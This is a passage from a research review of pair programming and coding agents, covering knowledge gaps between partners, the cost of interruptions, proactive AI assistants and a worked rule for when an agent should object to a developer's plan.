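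In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a version of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own program while seeing only short extracts of it.

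The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their programs much less. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. One student reported not having to think at all. When everyone then had to extend their program without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, even though it started with better code.

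The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, such as recognising which functions their program contained or explaining what a piece of code was for. There was no clear shortfall on the fourth type, which covered how the website would behave if somebody changed a piece of code. Those questions are probably the closest to judging an objection, which often depends on what a change would do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the students had lost track of their programs than that they would have judged an objection badly. A developer can also open the code before answering, which these students couldn't do.

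The way students reviewed the agent's edits may have mattered too. The seven who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by typing their next request. But these groups are tiny, and the file-by-file group had also done better on a test beforehand. Even that group scored lower on average than the students who had written their own code.

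Professional developers may know more, but they also have more to keep track of. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that all 14 developers who ran several AI sessions at once found coordinating and monitoring them a burden. One couldn't remember what they had told Copilot, and another sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in a different session. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers also have to work to understand code they didn't write, both while the agent is running and when they review the results.

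If one of these developers gets a warning about double payments, they may first have to recall why they wanted retries. The habits that kept human pairs engaged suggest some remedies. The developer could write the most delicate part of the code, and the agent could explain its plan as it works and ask about anything unclear. Balepur and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond to a lazily copied request by asking the user to review the code and restate the request in technical terms. They haven't tested this, and it could become very annoying.

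An easier remedy is to include more detail in the objection itself. Anthony needed only half a sentence from Ben because he already knew the rest. A developer returning from another session would need to see the line that sends the payment, the missing identifier and an example of a customer paying twice.

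## What happens when one partner knows much more than the other?

The partner who knows more usually makes the decisions, even when the other one is typing. Chong and Hurlbutt saw this repeatedly on Team B, whose pairs worked at one partner's desk with a single keyboard. In one session, Hugh, a newer team member, typed while Ilya, a senior colleague, told him what to enter, down to the dollar signs and parentheses. Ilya had him type a name and then delete it. Several times Hugh said "So" or "Uh" and got no further, and the few questions he managed to ask were about what to type.

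Hugh was the driver by the textbook definition, but Ilya did most of the thinking. Ilya was senior and had written a rough trial version of the code the week before, so he knew both the system and the task much better. Hugh said unusually little even for this team, and he contributed somewhat more later in the session. But in most of Team B's sessions, the partner who knew more about the task or the code dominated, whoever had the keyboard.

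### Why the less expert partner goes quiet

A partner who knows much less, as Hugh did, has trouble judging the expert's arguments. To disagree with Ilya about where to put a variable, Hugh would have needed to know how the rest of the system worked. He could have asked, but the answer might have taken a while. A programmer on Team A told the researchers that he became largely passive when he joined a task on its second or third day, because he didn't want to hold up the work by asking for background. When a partner silently goes along like this, nobody finds out whether he would have had a good objection.

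Williams and Kessler suggested that novices could make experts reconsider their assumptions by asking them to go over the logic of the code. Chong and Hurlbutt think this is unrealistic when time is short. Embarrassment also keeps some novices quiet. Ververs, Berger and Prechelt (2025), in *Managing Power Gaps as an Element of Pair Programming Skill*, quote Plonka and colleagues' finding that less experienced developers worried about slowing their partners down or looking stupid. In the sessions Plonka and colleagues filmed, these novices avoided driving and stopped asking and answering questions.

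A larger study, of 587 students, supports this. According to Ververs and colleagues, Bowman and colleagues (2019) found that students with a more experienced partner typed less, put in less effort and understood less of the material. Some of them may have understood less because they had less experience to begin with.

The newest people in Chong and Hurlbutt's study, however, did ask questions. Both teams hired programmers during the visits, and the new hires freely interrupted the work in their first week to have code explained, probably because they were new. The visits ended soon afterwards, so it isn't clear how long this lasted. New hires know less about the code than anyone else on the team, so a large knowledge gap isn't enough to stop people from asking questions. It also seems to matter whether they think their questions are welcome.

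When one partner on Team A knew more, that partner usually explained the technical material until both understood it well enough, and then they paired normally. New hires needed about a week to catch up. These gaps were easier to close than Team B's because everyone on Team A had at least eight years of professional experience and most of the code was, according to one programmer, variations on a theme. On Team B, experience ranged from three years to more than twenty, and a senior member admitted that the system's design had become hard to explain to newcomers, so an hour of explanation might not have brought Hugh anywhere near Ilya's level.

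### Knowing the system and knowing how to program

Chong and Hurlbutt use "expertise" for a mixture of skill and knowledge. *Explaining Pair Programming Session Dynamics from Knowledge Gaps* (Zieris and Prechelt, 2021) separates two kinds of knowledge that a task can require. System knowledge is about the particular program, while general knowledge covers software development as a whole, including languages, tools and methods. In the payment example, knowing that a repeated request can charge a customer twice is general knowledge. Knowing which file sends the request, or what the payment company has agreed to, is system knowledge.

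Zieris and Prechelt analysed 26 recordings from nine companies and found that the pairs mostly dealt with gaps in system knowledge. Partners first evened out their knowledge of the system, then explored unfamiliar parts of it together. Differences in general knowledge hardly got in the way. They let one partner teach the other, but pairs only did this after dealing with the gaps in their system knowledge. When both partners lacked the same general knowledge, they struggled to build it up together during a session.

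Prechelt's lecture slides, *Pair Programming (PP)*, describe five combinations of knowledge gaps. The gaps depend on the task, so the same two people can have none on one task and large ones on the next.

| Combination | What the partners know | What tends to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No relevant gaps | Both know the system and have the skills | Either could do the task alone, so pairing adds little unless correctness is critical |
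| One-sided system gap | One knows the system better, often after starting the task alone | The other may not notice the gap or understand the first partner's ideas |
| Shared system gap | Neither knows the relevant parts of the system | They explore together, but one often understands something first and has to wait |
| Complementary gaps | One knows the system, the other has better general skills | Each can help the other |
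| Two large gaps | Both know too little about the system and about the technology | The session can break down, and a different pair or a much smaller task may be better |

Together, the partners need a complete understanding of the relevant parts of the system but only moderate general skill. Prechelt concludes that system knowledge matters more than programming skill in real projects. He also criticises the many experiments that gave students isolated tasks, because the students had no larger system to know. Arisholm's consultants were professionals but presumably all new to the coffee machine program, so their seniority mostly reflected general knowledge.

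Ilya knew things about the system that Hugh didn't, and Hugh may also have known things that Ilya didn't. Prechelt advises the partner with the head start to explain what they have done so far, which makes the gap visible, but Ilya dictated the result instead.

### A newcomer who knew more Java

Prechelt thinks pairing works best when each partner can fill gaps in the other's knowledge, but such a pairing can still go wrong. In one recorded session, a programmer in his first week at a German company was adding a toolbar to a calendar. The colleague assigned to show him around knew more about the system but had only about three months' experience as a developer. The newcomer knew more about software design and about Java, the language they were using.

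Early on, the guide explained that almost every component needed its own licence key. The newcomer could hardly believe this and asked again whether it was necessary. The guide searched the code, found a single use of the key and conceded that his information was probably out of date. The newcomer barely knew the system, but his general knowledge was enough to make him doubt the rule.

His other questions helped less. *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill* counts twelve abrupt changes of topic, which stretched 30 seconds of explanation to about ten minutes without teaching him anything new. Later, another colleague came to help, and the guide sat quietly while the newcomer asked the questions. When the colleague left, the guide gave the newcomer the keyboard, remarking that the newcomer had kept up better. From then on, the guide mostly supplied the names of classes (the building blocks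 of a Java program). He suggested a name for a new method, and the newcomer typed a different one without answering. When the newcomer offered to swap back, the guide declined, saying he was at the limits of his knowledge.

In their study of power gaps, Ververs and colleagues use this session to show how a knowledge gap becomes a power gap, in which one partner feels they have fewer opportunities to take part. A partner who withdraws asks fewer questions and learns less, which widens the knowledge gap and makes rejoining even harder. Ververs and colleagues believe the power gap arose even though the newcomer, who offered the keyboard several times, was not domineering. The guide became more active when the remaining work was repetitive and the newcomer suggested that they take turns at ten classes each.

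The researchers couldn't see power gaps directly, so they inferred them from how partners reacted to each other. They also looked for sessions that felt dysfunctional, and they stress that many pairs with large knowledge gaps have little or no trouble. The recordings are much better evidence of how a partner can be shut out than of how often it happens.

### Explaining too little or too much

*Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill* argues that good pairs maintain togetherness and keep an eye on expediency, and an expert can damage both. Expediency here means a sensible balance between finishing the task and longer-term goals, such as filling gaps in a partner's knowledge.

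One problem is that the partner who knows more may explain too little, which the paper calls "Losing the Partner". In one session, a programmer said that some of the code didn't fit their approach but never explained why. His partner asked four questions in about two minutes and got no real answer to any of them. When the programmer then suggested just trying to write the code, his partner said, "Yeah, sure," without a proper basis for judging the plan.

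The opposite mistake is "Drowning the Partner". Two programmers, whom the paper calls P1 and P3, had just replaced several copies of the number 0.01 with a single named value. P1 knew more about the server side of the system, and P3 knew more about the part that users see. P1 then spent about two minutes explaining, with hypothetical examples, why two identical numbers might be unrelated, while P3 objected that this was irrelevant to their code and insisted, with growing annoyance, that he had understood.

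After the session, P3 complained about lectures he hadn't asked for. P1 replied that on some topics a partner doesn't realise there is a question to ask. This is a strong argument for speaking up uninvited, and it applies equally to a coding agent that sees a danger the developer hasn't thought of. P3 accepted at least part of this argument. According to Ververs and colleagues, he said many of the explanations had helped and he didn't want them to stop completely.

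P3 had already ignored some good advice. About twenty minutes before the lecture on 0.01, the pair had been testing whether a function returned the right list of values. P1 recommended comparing the values one by one with a strict check, which would fail if a number came back as text. His explanation wandered, P3 kept interrupting it, and P3 chose a looser check. When they came back to the question, P1 told P3 to change one of the expected numbers to text and run the test again. The test still passed, which showed that the check was too loose.

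P3 then tried to write the stricter version and got stuck on the loop it required. Ververs and colleagues infer that he had rejected the advice because he didn't know how to follow it and didn't want to ask. P3 never said this, and he may have just stopped listening. Either way, a single changed value persuaded him after several minutes of explanation had failed.

At another point in the same session, P1's objection was a false alarm. He said that a test had to allow for shops that didn't have the data in question. P3 answered that the program couldn't call the function for those shops, so any check belonged elsewhere. P1 agreed at once, but P3 kept talking about the mistake. Ververs and colleagues think P3 reacted so strongly because P1 had presented a guess as a fact, and because of what had happened earlier in the session.

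P3 dismissed a sound objection about general programming but correctly rejected a mistaken one about a program he had started writing himself. Two episodes from one session don't establish a rule, though they fit the idea that a partner can judge some kinds of objection better than others.

Some experts handle such gaps much better. *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill* cites two good habits from a 2015 study of knowledge transfer by Plonka and colleagues: making one's thinking visible and letting the learner work something out alone. Later in the calendar session, the newcomer asked his guide whether he knew how a certain Java technique worked, and then whether he wanted an explanation. This was the newcomer's first pair programming session, while the programmer who ignored his partner's four questions had six years of practice.

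Ververs and colleagues expect learners to help too, by saying what they want to know and showing whether they have understood an explanation, since an expert who gets no reaction can't tell what to explain next. One programmer they interviewed sometimes lets a colleague follow a bad idea into a dead end, if there is time, so that the colleague learns from it. In an agent, this would be silent compliance, which could be useful in a programming course but would be a very bad idea when writing code that handles payments.

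### A disagreement in which both are right

A developer and a coding agent will often each know things the other doesn't. The agent usually has broad general knowledge and can quickly gain some system knowledge by reading the project's files. But the developer may know things that aren't in any file, such as what a feature is for, why a strange line of code exists or which repair failed last year. The recorded pairs all worked before coding agents existed, so their experience applies here only by analogy.

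In the payment example, the agent warns about double charges, and the developer answers that the payment company discards identical requests that arrive within a minute. This is true, and the agent couldn't have learned it from the code. However, the agent has noticed that the shop's code writes the current time into every request, which the developer has forgotten, so no two attempts will be identical.

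If the developer gives way and drops the retries, the checkout page keeps failing, but if the agent gives way, some customers pay twice. A better solution is to build the request once and send exactly the same copy each time. With two seconds between attempts, every copy arrives well within the minute.

Finding this solution requires the developer to explain the payment company's rule and the agent to point to the line that stops the rule from working. An agent that only apologised for its false alarm would not point to that line.

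### Which of them is more likely to give way?

The research on human pairs most clearly predicts that the developer will give way to the AI's fluent but wrong objections, at least when they concern general programming. Much like the partner who said "Yeah, sure", the developer may be unable to judge an objection and may not want to stop and check it.

The risk should be smaller when the objection concerns code the developer knows well, as it did when P3 corrected P1. But this protection weakens if an agent writes most of the code and the developer loses track of it, as Balepur and colleagues' students did.

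P3 also dismissed good advice, so a developer who can't follow an objection won't necessarily accept it. They may reject it, regardless of its quality, because the explanation is too long or the last three warnings were useless.

It is harder to predict from human pairs whether an agent will give way to a confident but wrong developer. The agent is a newcomer to the project's purpose and history, and people who can't judge an expert's claim often go along with it. But the newcomer in the calendar session didn't accept the rule about licence keys, and his doubts led the guide to check it. An agent can also search the code to check a claim, but this helps much less when the claim is about a phone call it didn't hear or a contract it has never seen.

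The usual human reasons for keeping quiet hardly apply to an agent, which has no reputation to lose by asking a stupid question. If an agent defers too easily, its training is a more likely cause. Recordings of people can't show how strong the effect of training is.

The comparison is imperfect on the developer's side too. A developer doesn't have to feel embarrassed in front of an agent, and can ask for the same explanation five times without keeping a colleague from their work. Every developer could therefore ask questions as freely as a new hire. The developer is also in charge, whereas Hugh was working with someone senior. But being in charge may not keep a developer from withdrawing, since the guide in the calendar session was responsible for showing the newcomer around and still withdrew.

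Human experts also reveal some of their doubts without meaning to. Ververs and colleagues treat long pauses, thinking aloud and broken-off sentences as signs that a programmer is unsure. An agent may write a guess in the same fluent prose as a fact. An agent that receives only typed messages also can't see that the developer is annoyed or has stopped reading.

An agent could say whether each objection rests on a general rule, a particular line of code or a guess, so that the developer can judge it more easily. Where possible, it could add a small demonstration like P1's changed value. The developer could tell the agent where to check a claim about the system, or write the fact down if there is nowhere to check it. Team A's new hires caught up in about a week, but an agent that keeps nothing between sessions won't build up knowledge of the payment company over time.

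## When is a partner's interruption worth its cost?

A correct objection can still come at a bad moment. A developer who is busy working something out has to read the objection, judge it and then find their place again. The interruption is worthwhile if it saves more time than this takes, but researchers have measured the time lost to interruptions much more often than the time saved.

### Two teams and 242 interruptions

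Chong and Siino (2006) compared two teams at a Silicon Valley startup in *Interruptions on Software Teams*. One team programmed in pairs in a large open room. The other team's programmers mostly worked alone, in cubicles or at home, and often talked over company chat. About once a week for seven months, the researchers sat behind the programmers and noted every time somebody turned away from the main task, whether to answer a colleague or to get a snack.

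They recorded 242 interruptions in about 40 hours. The hourly figures in this table follow from their counts and observation times.

| | Pair team | Solo team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time observed | 21 h 41 min | 18 h 29 min |
| Interruptions | 138 | 104 |
| Interruptions per hour | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Started by someone or something else, per hour | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Started by the programmer, per hour | 1.8 | 2.2 |
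| Average length | 1 min 55 s | 2 min 45 s |
| Interrupted time per hour | 12 min | 15 min |

So the pairs had slightly more interruptions per hour than the solo programmers, but got back to work sooner. (The paper's separate averages for different kinds of interruption imply about 2 minutes 56 seconds for the solo team, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

The pairs' work stopped for less than even those 12 minutes, because when a colleague had a question for one partner, the other generally kept working. The partner who had turned away could see and hear how the task was going, hurry back if the other got stuck, and catch up from what the other was doing. In one session, a programmer called Eric suddenly left in the middle of a discussion, and his partner, Dana, looked at the code and began to create the next class.

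Solo programmers had no partner to keep track of their work when they were distracted. One of them, Henry, started a test run that would take about five minutes and turned to his chat messages and email while he waited. Then his colleagues came to get him for lunch, and he left without checking the tests. In a pair, one partner would usually have watched the tests finish.

The pair programmers also had more control over when an interruption ended. They usually walked over to the colleague who had asked for help, so they could leave when they had said enough. On the solo team, visitors came to the programmer's cubicle and decided when to leave. Chong and Siino suspect that pair programmers also hurried back because they felt obliged to their waiting partner, though they didn't test this.

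A coding agent can keep working while the developer takes a phone call, but the developer returns to code they haven't seen. Chong and Siino suggested software that would let the partner who stayed record their actions so the other could review them quickly. An agent could easily keep such a record, but only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

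The two teams differed in much more than pairing, including their rooms and their use of chat, so the shorter interruptions may have other causes. A bigger problem with applying the results to pushback is that Chong and Siino counted diversions from the task, and a partner's remark about the task is not a diversion. They would not have counted Ben's remark to Anthony that adding one would always work.

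The researchers initially had a category called discrepancies, for moments when something a person notices doesn't fit what they know or expect. This is probably the closest category to an objection, but they dropped it because they couldn't reliably detect those moments. Their study therefore offers only indirect evidence about pushback. It suggests that having a partner makes interruptions from other people less disruptive, but it doesn't show how disruptive the partner's own interruptions are.

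### Annoyance is a poor measure of cost

Ma, Huang and Leach (2024), in *Breaking the Flow*, interrupted people on purpose. The researchers, from Duke and Vanderbilt universities, had 20 computer science students work in a room set up like an office. The students wrote part of a game of tic-tac-toe, answered questions about short programs and reviewed changes to a longer one. They didn't know that the experiment included six kinds of interruption:

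- a pop-up inviting them to another experiment on the lead researcher's behalf,
- a pop-up asking when they could attend a follow-up meeting,
- a pop-up advertising a seminar,
- a pop-up reminding them about a survey,
- a visit from a student who checked on their progress,
- a visit from a professor who asked when they could meet.

The invitation and the meeting request, which appeared to come from someone in authority, each added almost three minutes to the time students spent on a problem about understanding code. Interruptions slowed the students most on the easiest of these problems, where they added 230 seconds on average and more than doubled the time. On the hardest problem they added only 24 seconds, which could easily be due to chance. The visits had no significant effect on these times, but the times don't include the minutes spent on the visits themselves.

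Results from 20 people can be very unstable. In the review task, students who saw the seminar advertisement finished about half an hour sooner if somebody had also visited them in person, but the visit is unlikely to have saved them that much time.

The students rated visits 1.43 points more stressful than pop-ups on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, their wristbands recorded an increase in heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, after visits. Stress usually reduces this variation, so by this measure the visits relaxed them. (Vanderbilt University's *Software coders hate in-person interruptions*, a news article about the experiment, wrongly reports a reduction.)

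The wristband data may not mean that the students were calmer. Ma and colleagues compared only the 30 seconds before and after each interruption, and talking changes breathing, which affects the heartbeat. But the students' stress ratings were no better a guide to lost time. Students rated pop-ups as less stressful than visits, yet only pop-ups measurably slowed their reading of code. An agent's objections also appear on a screen, so developers might not notice how much time the objections take.

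Other research suggests that interruptions are much more disruptive. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), a position paper, cites a study in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If developers needed that long to recover from every objection, few objections would be worth making.

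A remark about the code in front of the developer should usually be less disruptive, because the developer can keep thinking about the same problem. But many developers now leave an agent to work while they do something else. If the agent warns them about payments while they are fixing the search page, the interruption is much more like one of the pop-ups, even though it is about their own project.

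### AI assistants that start the conversation

Studies of proactive assistants come closer to pushback because the assistant comments on the user's own code. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students write three small programs, each with a different version of an assistant that used GPT-4. One version helped only when the student asked. Another could also send messages and edit the code without being asked. The full version, Codellaborator, added a visible AI cursor with short status messages and let students attach a conversation to a particular line of code.

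| Version | How disruptive it felt (1 to 7) | Average time to interpret a response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responds only to the student | 1.56 | 34.5 s |
| Proactive, no visible cursor | 4.61 | 19.8 s |
| Codellaborator | 3.78 | 18.7 s |

The students found both proactive versions much more disruptive than the one that waited. They rated Codellaborator somewhat better than the other proactive version, but the difference was not statistically significant. They interpreted the proactive versions' responses seconds faster, but took about 17 minutes per program on average, with no significant difference between versions.

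Timing strongly affected how the students reacted. The assistant stepped in 398 times, and the students used its help 53% of the time, ignored it 35% of the time and found it disruptive 12% of the time. They used its help most often after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a comment in the code (69%) or running the program (67%). Debugging, where there was often an error message to discuss, accounted for 26% of all interactions but only 7% of disruptions.

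The assistant also offered help when a student had done nothing for 30 seconds, on the theory that an idle person has attention to spare. This worked badly because students who stopped typing were often thinking hard. Students also ignored about half of the messages that appeared when they finished a block of code. Many of these messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed more help, so good timing didn't make them useful.

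*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* reports a field study with professionals. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a proactive assistant into Fleet, a code editor from the software company JetBrains, and 15 developers used it in their normal work for five days. It offered suggestions about code quality 229 times, at three kinds of moment:

- after a commit, when the developer has just saved a finished set of changes to the project's history (155 times),
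- after the developer had declined an edit by the AI (39 times),
- after the developer had typed a request that the assistant classified as ambiguous (35 times).

The developers opened the suggestions 52% of the time after a commit, 46% after an ambiguous request and 31% after a declined edit. They actively dismissed 62% of the suggestions that followed a declined edit, and one said these felt "like advertisement". One developer said the suggestions after commits were appealing because they were still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code.

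This doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the offers also differed in other ways. A developer who has just declined an AI's edit might not want more help at any time. The result is perhaps more relevant to an agent that repeats an objection after the developer has overruled it. Developers may also open a suggestion without agreeing with it. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and one complained that the assistant had summarised a commit instead of reviewing it.

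Some suggestions caught real mistakes. One developer had followed a library's own guide and hadn't noticed that loading a file could cause an error until the assistant pointed it out.

Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret a proactive suggestion, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had requested. They attribute this partly to the form of the suggestions. Most proactive ones were patches that developers could apply directly, while 42% of the requested ones were example snippets they would have to adapt. They measured the time until a developer accepted or copied the code, so the averages leave out suggestions that developers read and rejected.

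Forty-five seconds is probably too low for an objection. A warning about double payments may come with no patch, and the developer has to decide whether their own idea was wrong.

A tool can also try to recognise a good moment from the way somebody is working. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a small model trained to predict, from signals such as typing speed, pauses and undo commands, whether a developer would accept a code completion. If acceptance seemed unlikely, the tool made no suggestion. Over four months of use by nine active developers, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the tool requested about 35% fewer suggestions.

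The filter probably can't explain the whole increase. If developers accept 18.4 of every 100 suggestions, and even a perfect filter removes only 35 that they would have rejected, they accept 18.4 of the remaining 65, or 28%. Better suggestions or a change in the kind of work developers were doing, for example, may also have contributed.

More importantly, a filter like this would be dangerous for objections because it selects for whatever the developer is likely to accept. A developer who is sure of a bad plan is likely to reject the warning they most need, so the filter would tend to hold it back.

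### A rule for when to speak

A rule for objections has to weigh what is at stake as well as whether the developer will listen. The following rule is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented. A partner should speak now if

p × q × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the objection is right,
- q is the chance that the other partner accepts it if it is right,
- L is the number of minutes it saves if it is right and the other partner accepts it,
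- c is the number of minutes it costs to hear, including the time needed to get back to work.

Suppose an agent is adding the payment retries and suspects that customers could pay twice. The agent has a 40% chance of being right, and the developer has a 50% chance of accepting a correct warning. Changing the design now would save 60 minutes of later repairs. The developer is concentrating on something else, so the developer would lose 5 minutes to the interruption.

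The expected saving is 0.4 × 0.5 × 60 = 12 minutes. Subtracting the 5 minutes lost to the interruption leaves a net gain of 7 minutes, so the objection is worth making.

But an objection that passes the test now may still do more good later. The developer may be about to commit some changes, which would be a natural break. By then, a little more code will depend on the retries, so the warning would save only 50 minutes, but hearing it would take just 1 minute. The net gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 50 − 1 = 9 minutes, so it is better to wait.

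With the other numbers unchanged, speaking now breaks even when p is one in six, so the rule allows five of every six objections to be false alarms. We would need experiments on agents to know how often their objections are right, but the rule is too lenient about false alarms in two ways.

The estimated net gain of 7 minutes from speaking now assumes that a false alarm takes only the time needed to hear it. But a developer may also accept a wrong objection and spend time changing sound code. If this happens with 20% of false alarms and wastes 20 minutes each time, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.4 minutes, which reduces the net gain to 4.6 minutes.

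False alarms can also make developers less willing to listen next time. Wu and colleagues cite research which found that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. If false alarms lower q from 50% to 20%, the expected saving in the original example falls to 4.8 minutes. That is less than the 5 minutes lost to the interruption, so the agent would no longer warn the developer about the same danger.

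If the danger is serious, the agent shouldn't stay silent because the developer is sceptical. It can try to raise q with evidence, such as a short test in which one order produces two charges. L should also include harm to other people. Customers who are charged twice lose money even if the developer can fix the code in a few minutes.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more formal version of this trade-off to agents' questions. The agent compares how much it expects to gain from an answer with the mental effort the question demands from the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

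*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes a score for agents that equals their task success minus a penalty for taking up the user's attention. The penalty depends on the number of interruptions, the effort of reading them and whether the agent could have avoided asking. In the main example, each unit of attention lowers the score by three points on a 100-point scale.

A factor like q is less necessary for questions than for objections. An objection achieves nothing if the developer rejects it, whereas the answer to a question usually gives the agent something it can use.

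### When waiting loses

Waiting is worthwhile only if the time a warning could save doesn't shrink too quickly. In the payment example, speaking now has a net gain of 7 minutes. Waiting for the natural break has the same net gain if the warning can still save 40 minutes, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 − 1 = 7. If it can save less, the agent should interrupt.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how quickly information loses its value as an agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues removed an essential detail from a task's instructions and supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. In comparison runs, they never supplied it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the coding tasks, which were repairs to real software.

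| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Where to find the input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| A rule the solution must follow | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

On these coding tasks, earlier information was generally better, but even very late information helped. Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that information supplied after the midpoint leads to worse results than never supplying it. That isn't true of these coding tasks, though it fits some of their results on short tasks with other software tools a little better. In those short tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through raised success from 40% to 78%, but learning it at 70% made no difference, because by then the agent had probably used most of its few actions on the wrong thing.

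The samples were small, with 21 to 31 combinations of model and task in each row of the table. The experiment also tested what happens when an agent receives a correction, whereas in pushback the agent corrects the developer. Still, L should fall for much the same reason in both cases, because more and more work depends on the mistake.

The models didn't time their own questions well. In a separate test with office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but an agent should raise doubts about what the developer wants before it edits anything, while doubts about a method's name can wait until the commit.

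When a command is irreversible, the saving from a warning drops to zero as soon as the command runs. Suppose the developer also asks the agent to run a script that resends all of yesterday's unanswered payments. If the agent raises the danger of double charges only after running it, the warning comes too late to prevent them, so L is zero and the net gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1 minute. The warning may still help with refunds.

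Such a command can also usually do more harm. If sorting out the double charges would take ten hours, the net gain from speaking first is 0.4 × 0.5 × 600 − 5 = 115 minutes. The warning would be worth making even with only a 2% chance of being right.

Many developers seem to want interruptions at such moments. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. But many of these developers also approved some actions without looking closely, so just asking permission to run the script may not make them think. The request should warn them that some of these customers may already have paid.

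## What changes when an AI replaces the human partner?

People seem to get about as much done with an AI partner as with a human one, although the studies are too small to be sure. How they work changes more clearly. They explain themselves less to an AI, ignore it more easily and check its suggestions less carefully than a human's. Most of this evidence comes from students, and from AI tools much weaker than today's coding agents.

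### Is "pair programmer" the right name?

GitHub has advertised Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". *Is AI the better programming partner?* (Ma, Wu and Koedinger, 2023) reviewed the research and found too little of it to judge how AI and human partners compare. Most studies compared programmers using Copilot with programmers working alone, and the results conflicted. In one study, Copilot users finished 56% sooner, while another found no significant difference in how many finished in time.

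In an experiment by Imai, programmers added more lines of code with Copilot than with a human partner, but they deleted more of those lines in the next session. Ma, Wu and Koedinger doubt that added lines are a good measure of productivity, because a programmer can accept a whole suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

Some researchers objected to calling work with an AI assistant "pair programming". As Ma, Wu and Koedinger describe this view, the resemblance is superficial because the productive conversation between human partners is missing. The tool may do much of the typing, but the programmer still has to understand every statement and often has to take over. *Coding assistants do not replace pair programming* (2023), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the assistants as useful for writing code faster and getting unstuck, but expresses frustration that people call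 them a replacement for pairing.

Ma, Wu and Koedinger treat working with an AI tool as comparable to pair programming because the programmer and the tool work on the same task on the same device. They also point out that human pairs spend about a third of their time mainly communicating, and that programmers in another study spent about a third of theirs checking Copilot's suggestions (22%) or writing prompts (12%). But during that time with Copilot, the programmer does all the checking, so nobody checks the programmer's own reasoning.

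Coding agents have weakened the critics' case, since an agent can discuss a design for as long as the developer likes. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asked developers about the best togetherness, or mutual understanding, they had ever reached with a person and with an agent. Among the 140 agent users who had experienced some with both, roughly equal numbers reported more with an agent and more with a person. These are memories of their best sessions, however, and a developer can feel that an agent understands the plan when it doesn't.

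### Similar scores from small samples

*Trade-offs for Substituting a Human with an Agent* (Kuttal, Ong and colleagues, 2021) compared human partners with a simulated AI partner before a suitable AI existed. Eight students and six professionals each worked with PairBuddy, an agent with an animated face and a synthetic voice. Two people secretly operated it, choosing its replies from a script and editing the code on its behalf. For comparison, 18 students worked in nine human pairs, with the partners in separate rooms. Everyone had 40 minutes to write tests and code for a tic-tac-toe game.

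On a 100-point scale, the human pairs averaged 50 for progress and 89 for code quality, while the people working with the agent averaged 66 and 98. Neither difference was statistically significant, but there were too few sessions to show that the partners were equally good. The comparison also favoured the agent, because its operators knew the task well and only the group working with it included professionals.

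One human pair accounts for almost all of the difference in quality. It scored 18, so the other eight pairs must have averaged about 98, the same as the people who worked with the agent. The two students in that pair followed a bad approach for the entire session, and neither objected to it. Instead, they made comments like "that looks good".

Women scored 76 for progress with the agent and 42 with a human partner, a statistically significant difference, while men scored about the same with either. But only seven women worked with the agent, some of them professionals, so the result needs a larger test.

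In *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 39 undergraduates in a web development course for a semester in late 2024. Each student completed six assignments in class: two with human teammates and no AI, two with human teammates and AI, and two alone with AI. The AI tools were GitHub Copilot and a chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. A program graded whatever the students had finished by the end of class.

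| Who worked on the assignment | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Human teammates with AI | 60 |
| Human teammates without AI | 47 |
| One student with AI | 33 |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Students who had AI did better if they also had a human teammate. The study doesn't settle whether a human teammate is better than an AI one (the last two rows), or whether adding AI helps a human pair, although Lyu and colleagues write that pairs with AI outperformed both other groups. Their test also treated the scores as independent, even though the same students appeared in every row.

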